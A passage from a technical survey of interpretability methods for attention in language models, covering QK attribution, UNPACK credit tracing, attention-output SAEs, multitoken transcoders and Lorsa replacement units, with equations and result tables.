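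Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the true properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as both properties fit in the head. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the method could no longer separate them.

The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. For each of five categories, these heads matched items to the category using a single dimension. To test this, the researchers swapped two tokens' key components along these five dimensions. This moved much more attention from one token to the other than swapping five random dimensions did, but it didn't move all of it, so the heads also use other information.

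A second task placed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A model can find the answer by the object's identity or by its place in the order, and some heads use both. In Llama, order took up two or three dimensions and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Because the score is linear in the query, they could also divide it between these two sources:

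$$s_j = s_j^{\text{order}} + s_j^{\text{identity}} + s_j^{\text{rest}}$$

In the example shown, the head relied more on identity than on order, which may be partly because identity has more dimensions. Order and identity also added to the scores of some wrong boxes, an error that can be hard to see after softmax. Part of the score remained unexplained. If the order and identity directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set the researcher removes first, which here was order.

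The main limitation of a contrast is that a researcher has to know what to look for, because a contrast finds only the property used to define it. QK attribution can find unexpected pairs of features, such as "harm detection" with "refuse and redirect".

### Credit through queries, keys and values

One can also ask where the query and key behind a head's score came from. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, May 2026) introduced UNPACK, which traces an answer back through all three inputs of each head, using one forward pass and no SAE.

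UNPACK starts with how much each head and MLP contributes directly to the predicted token. It divides a head's contribution among the tokens the head attends to, and then among the earlier components that supplied its keys, queries and values. For the keys, it holds the query fixed, so the score splits into one term for each earlier component at the attended token:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c x_i^\top W_{QK}\, c_j$$

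Here $c_j$ is what component c wrote at position j. The method measures a component's influence on a head by how much its terms vary between tokens. It traces credit backwards until it reaches the token embeddings.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts of the gift task in GPT-2 small. The recipient was the highest-ranked token in 97 per cent of the prompts when credit passed through keys, queries and values, compared with 21 per cent for the best variant that passed credit only through the keys. The method also recovered three connections known from earlier work on this circuit, one each through the keys, queries and values. The expected heads appeared in at least 95 per cent of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better.

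The results also provide a measured case of two mentions of one name playing different roles, like "John" in the earlier invented example. Chen and colleagues traced the model's preference for the giver over the recipient back to both mentions of the giver's name. Credit is in per cent of all positive credit, and the last column adds the two:

| Model | First mention | Second mention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
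| GPT-2 small | 22.2 | 7.3 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 27.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 38.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 4.6 |

In the 1.4B and 6.9B models, the two mentions have large, opposite effects that nearly cancel when added. These effects are credits assigned to tokens rather than indirect effects of features, but summing over positions would lose the same information.

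How to divide credit between inputs is partly a choice, and Chen and colleagues gave keys, queries and values a third each. Credit also accumulates in MLPs and early heads because many paths pass through them, and the researchers could filter these out only because they already knew which type of input to examine. They did not test the method on any other task. The method describes what the model computed on a prompt, but does not test what would happen after an intervention. UNPACK assigns credit to whole heads and MLPs, so it can identify a head that shaped a query but not the information that the head supplied.

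## Replacing attention layers with sparse units

Tracing an answer to a particular attention head often doesn't explain the answer, because many heads do several unrelated things. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence of this. For example, heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also complete acronyms, and an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90 per cent of them. Several heads can also perform one operation together, which researchers call attention superposition, so that no single head's attention pattern explains the operation.

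Transcoders deal with a similar problem in MLPs by replacing them with sparse features. Replacing attention layers in the same way would give each transfer between tokens its own node in the graph, with a description of what moved.

### Features of the attention output

The simplest approach leaves the attention layer unchanged and trains an SAE on its output. The SAE reads only the output at one token, but that output is already a sum of what the heads copied from this token and earlier ones. Let $u^h_j$ be what head h copies from token j, and let $w_{enc}$ be a feature's encoder vector. Apart from a constant, the feature's pre-activation at token i is

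$$p_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(w_{enc} \cdot u^h_j\big)$$

Each term is the contribution of one head and one source token. In 2024, researchers studying GPT-2 small applied this step recursively. They started with a feature at one token, found the source token that contributed most, and split the vector at that token into residual-stream features. They then traced the strongest of these to attention features in earlier layers and repeated the procedure. They couldn't trace through MLPs, and they held attention patterns fixed at every step.

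The method answered an open question about how GPT-2 small tells the two names apart in the gift task. Earlier work had found that the model uses a positional signal, but not what the signal was. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it could have been the absolute position of the first "John" or its distance from the second.

The researchers zeroed the layer 5 attention features at the second "John" one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there at least once over 100 prompts, but only three, when zeroed, reduced the model's preference for the right name by more than 0.2 on average. One of the three is active on a repeated name that earlier followed "and", as "John" does here, and the other two are active on a repeated name that earlier preceded "and".

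They then tested this explanation without the SAE. At the second mention of the name, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a different prompt. That prompt had other names and extra text both before and between the mentions, but the repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, measured relative to zeroing those outputs. When the other prompt differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and", the model kept about 43 per cent. The order relative to "and" therefore matters far more than the number of tokens. The model may have kept the 43 per cent because it has other cues, or because "alongside" works partly like "and".

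A graph of whole heads would not have shown this, because all three features came mainly from the same head. That head's attention pattern looks like ordinary induction whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

The researchers also partly explained why a later head attends to one of the names. Along one path into that head, eight pairs of features accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in the attention scores, compared with about 15 per cent for all the terms that included an error. The pairs raised the second name's score when it was the recipient and lowered it when it was the giver. This was an early use of feature pairs to explain attention, but it required a separate calculation for a path the researchers had already chosen. The attention features themselves do not explain the attention pattern.

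The SAEs weren't accurate enough to trace the whole circuit. Inserting the SAE for any one of layers 1 to 6 left performance on the task roughly unchanged. The SAEs for layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it noticeably, and those for later layers changed the model's predictions in other ways.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later added features of this kind to graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. With attention features as nodes, an edge no longer sums over every route through the heads, and the graph shows the layer and token where each transfer happened. They found this only moderately useful, because the new features were often easy to guess from the ones already in the graph.

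### Multitoken transcoders

An attention-output feature activates only at the token that receives the information. Jermyn and colleagues therefore developed multitoken transcoders, whose features also activate at the source token. These transcoders take the residual stream at every token of the prompt as input and predict the output of either the attention layer or the whole layer, including its MLP.

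An encoder first computes the activation $a_{f,j}$ of feature f at each source token j. The feature then moves to later tokens by a weighted mix of the attention patterns of the model's own heads:

$$z_{f,i} = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(c_{f,0}\,\mathbb{1}(i=j) + \sum_h c_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\,a_{f,j}$$

Finally, a decoder writes the feature's direction at token i with strength $z_{f,i}$. Training sets the weights c, which stay the same for every prompt. The weight $c_{f,0}$ lets a feature remain at its own token, which is useful for imitating an MLP. Jermyn and colleagues call the list of weights a head loading vector. The head loadings of Kamath and colleagues instead measure how much each head contributed to an edge on a particular prompt.

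Suppose a feature has activation 2 at token 3 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads. If these heads attend from token 8 to token 3 with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the feature's strength at token 8 is 2 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.56.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction. Attention weights can also be negative, and a common kind of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers don't know what this pattern is for.

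To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of their sparse replacement layer in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and those features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They consider this moderate evidence that operations are spread across heads.

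They also found signs that operations are spread over layers. One SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers. A replacement for a single layer would therefore split some operations in two.

The researchers also tested whether a feature should be chosen together with the way it moves. When they took the source features from an ordinary SAE, which ignores movement, the results were harder to interpret and mostly less accurate. They concluded that what a head moves is probably linked to where the head moves it, and that methods should study both together.

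But the transcoder takes its attention patterns from the model, so it can't explain them. A reader can see from many examples that a feature attends to surprising items, but can't tell which query and key information caused this. Jermyn and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question. They tried to answer it by learning matched pairs of query and key features, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of pairs, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the pairs reproduced. They describe all these results as preliminary.

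### Units with their own attention patterns

Jermyn et al. tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one that computes its own attention patterns. They found some interpretable heads, but the results were generally messy, which they blamed mostly on training difficulties. He et al., from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, later got a similar design to work, which they call low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa).

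A Lorsa layer reads the same input as the original attention layer and learns to predict its output. It contains thousands of small attention heads, here called units. Each unit has one vector $w_v$ that reads from source tokens and one vector $w_o$ that it writes at the destination. Its activation at token i is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\big(w_v \cdot x_j\big)$$

The layer keeps only the units with the largest activations at each token and adds up their outputs $z_i w_o$. Each unit's activation $z_i$ is itself a sum over source tokens, and its terms show how much each token contributed. He and colleagues call these terms the unit's z pattern.

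Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa computes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ from query and key weights of its own. These are expensive, so units share them in groups:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units that share an attention pattern | 64 | 128 |
| Distinct attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
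| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

A Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. A group of units that share an attention pattern is almost an ordinary attention head, except that only a few of its value dimensions are active at a time. The same explanation of where the units attend therefore applies to the whole group, even if they carry different information. In some groups, the units have no apparent connection in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that this raises doubts about interpreting each unit separately.

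They would prefer simpler and more independent queries and keys, but performance fell sharply when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. This agrees with experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, in which single-direction pairs failed. A head that performs induction, for example, has to compare many possible preceding words, which may need many dimensions.

One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". Its value vector reads features for "you" and "your", and its output activates a feature that promotes "you". The features that matter most are those for the current word on the query side, and those for "you" and the word before it on the key side. If "thank you" occurred earlier and the current word is "thank", the unit attends to the earlier "you" and copies it. Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit, so studying either head alone would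 reveal only part of the mechanism.

He and colleagues find the features that direct a unit's attention by removing one feature from either the queries or the keys, recomputing the attention pattern and measuring how much it changes. Recomputing the pattern accounts for the competition between tokens in the softmax, which a list of score terms leaves out. But they report the largest change over a million tokens, so a feature's influence on a particular prompt may be smaller.

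### Numbers on their way to the equals sign

Lorsa units can supply a step missing from the general graph in the addition study by Ameisen and colleagues, the transfer of the two numbers to "=". For "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found six units that bring information to the last token:

| Number | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43; last digit 4 to 6; last digit 6 to 8 |
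| 62 | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 |

No single unit identifies either number. But 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 whose last digit fits both of the other conditions, and 62 is the only number from 55 to 63 that ends in 2. The model can therefore recover both numbers from rough properties. The number features in the addition study represent the same kinds of properties.

The same unit can behave differently for other operations. The unit for a last digit of 2 responds to the second number in addition, to the smaller number in subtraction, and only to 2 or 12 as the second number in multiplication. A description based only on addition prompts would be too simple.

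The researchers also measured interpretability more broadly by having GPT-4o write a description of each unit from example texts and then use it to predict the unit's behaviour on other texts. In 24 comparisons with attention-output SAEs in Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15.

### Graphs with transcoders and Lorsa

He et al. first combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model. They obtained a clear graph of induction but nothing more interesting, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. According to the project page for OpenMOSS's software library, *Llamascopium*, the team introduced the same combination for larger models in February 2026. The team calls the results complete replacement models because sparse units replace both the MLPs and the attention layers.

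Anyone can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced this in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. One Lorsa set on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page is labelled "16k-k64", which suggests about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at each token.

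In these graphs, triangles represent Lorsa units and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle opens example texts with the unit's z patterns. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting it also brings up a list of the features that contributed most to the unit's attention, both individually and in query-key pairs. A reader can therefore follow information into a unit at one token and out of it at another, then look up why the unit attended as it did.

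Neither the announcement nor the tool's description reports how much of Qwen's output these graphs trace to features and how much to error nodes. The graphs show what the method can display, but not how complete a typical explanation is.

### Which unit carried the edge, and why it attended there

Suppose a graph shows that information moved from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" in the induction example. What a reader could learn about this edge depends on the design:

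| Design | What carried the information | Why it attended there |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | A feature whose contributing heads vary by prompt | Unexplained; the pattern comes from the model's heads |
| Multitoken transcoder | A feature with a fixed mix of heads | Unexplained; the pattern is a mix of the model's own |
| Lorsa | A unit with one direction to read and one to write | Query and key features explain the unit's own pattern |

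Only Lorsa can be used to answer both questions, but its answer to the second describes the replacement layer rather than the original one. Training compares the outputs of the two layers, not their attention patterns, so a Lorsa unit could produce the right output by attending to a different token from the original model. In one test, Lorsa left 11.2 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained when its query and key weights started as copies of the model's and were then trained, and 12.4 per cent when the copies were kept fixed. He et al. conclude that Lorsa learns information that the original weights don't contain. This improves reconstruction, but it is also a reason to check an explanation of attention by intervening on the original model.

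All three designs add reconstruction error to the attention step, which is exact in a frozen attribution graph. Graphs built from them therefore need error nodes for attention layers as well as MLPs. Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs instead because of such errors.

Lorsa generally has larger errors than an SAE on the same attention layer, partly because its task is harder. An SAE only has to reproduce its own input. Their errors tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same structure.

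Much of the added capacity also went unused, because most Lorsa units and most attention-output SAE features were inactive despite the researchers' efforts to prevent this. OpenMOSS later identified the main cause of dead features as the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which vary in relatively few directions. The project page for *Language-Model-SAEs*, an earlier name of its software, reports a new way to initialise the dictionaries that improves training on such data.

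It is also hard to say how widely operations are spread over heads. For each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90 per cent of its output. About half the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and another eighth needed more. Elsewhere, they say that about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads, which may refer only to those that need at least three. These figures depend on the units that Lorsa learned, and a larger or smaller dictionary could divide the same operations differently.

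*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its own attention becomes sparse, instead of replacing the attention layers afterwards. To account for 90 per cent of the attribution on each edge, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it needed five heads instead of more than forty. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

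### The choice of positions returns

Neuronpedia's description of its graphs doesn't mention combining them across prompts. Doing so would again require choosing between aligning token positions and summing over them, because a Lorsa unit can be active at many tokens and read from many others.

Summing over token positions would lose less for units whose function includes a relation between tokens than it does for ordinary features. For example, He and colleagues found units described as "previous token is 'make'" and "induction for last names". These descriptions remain useful without token positions because they state where the information came from relative to where it went. In the 2026 conference version, He, Wang and colleagues also report units that perform induction on characters within tokens.

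Other units would be harder to sum over token positions. Some units in Llama 3.1 8B attend from all later tokens in a sentence to words about one topic, such as the presidency. Such a unit could pass the threshold because many small effects add up. False paths could also still arise wherever a unit reads from different tokens at different positions.
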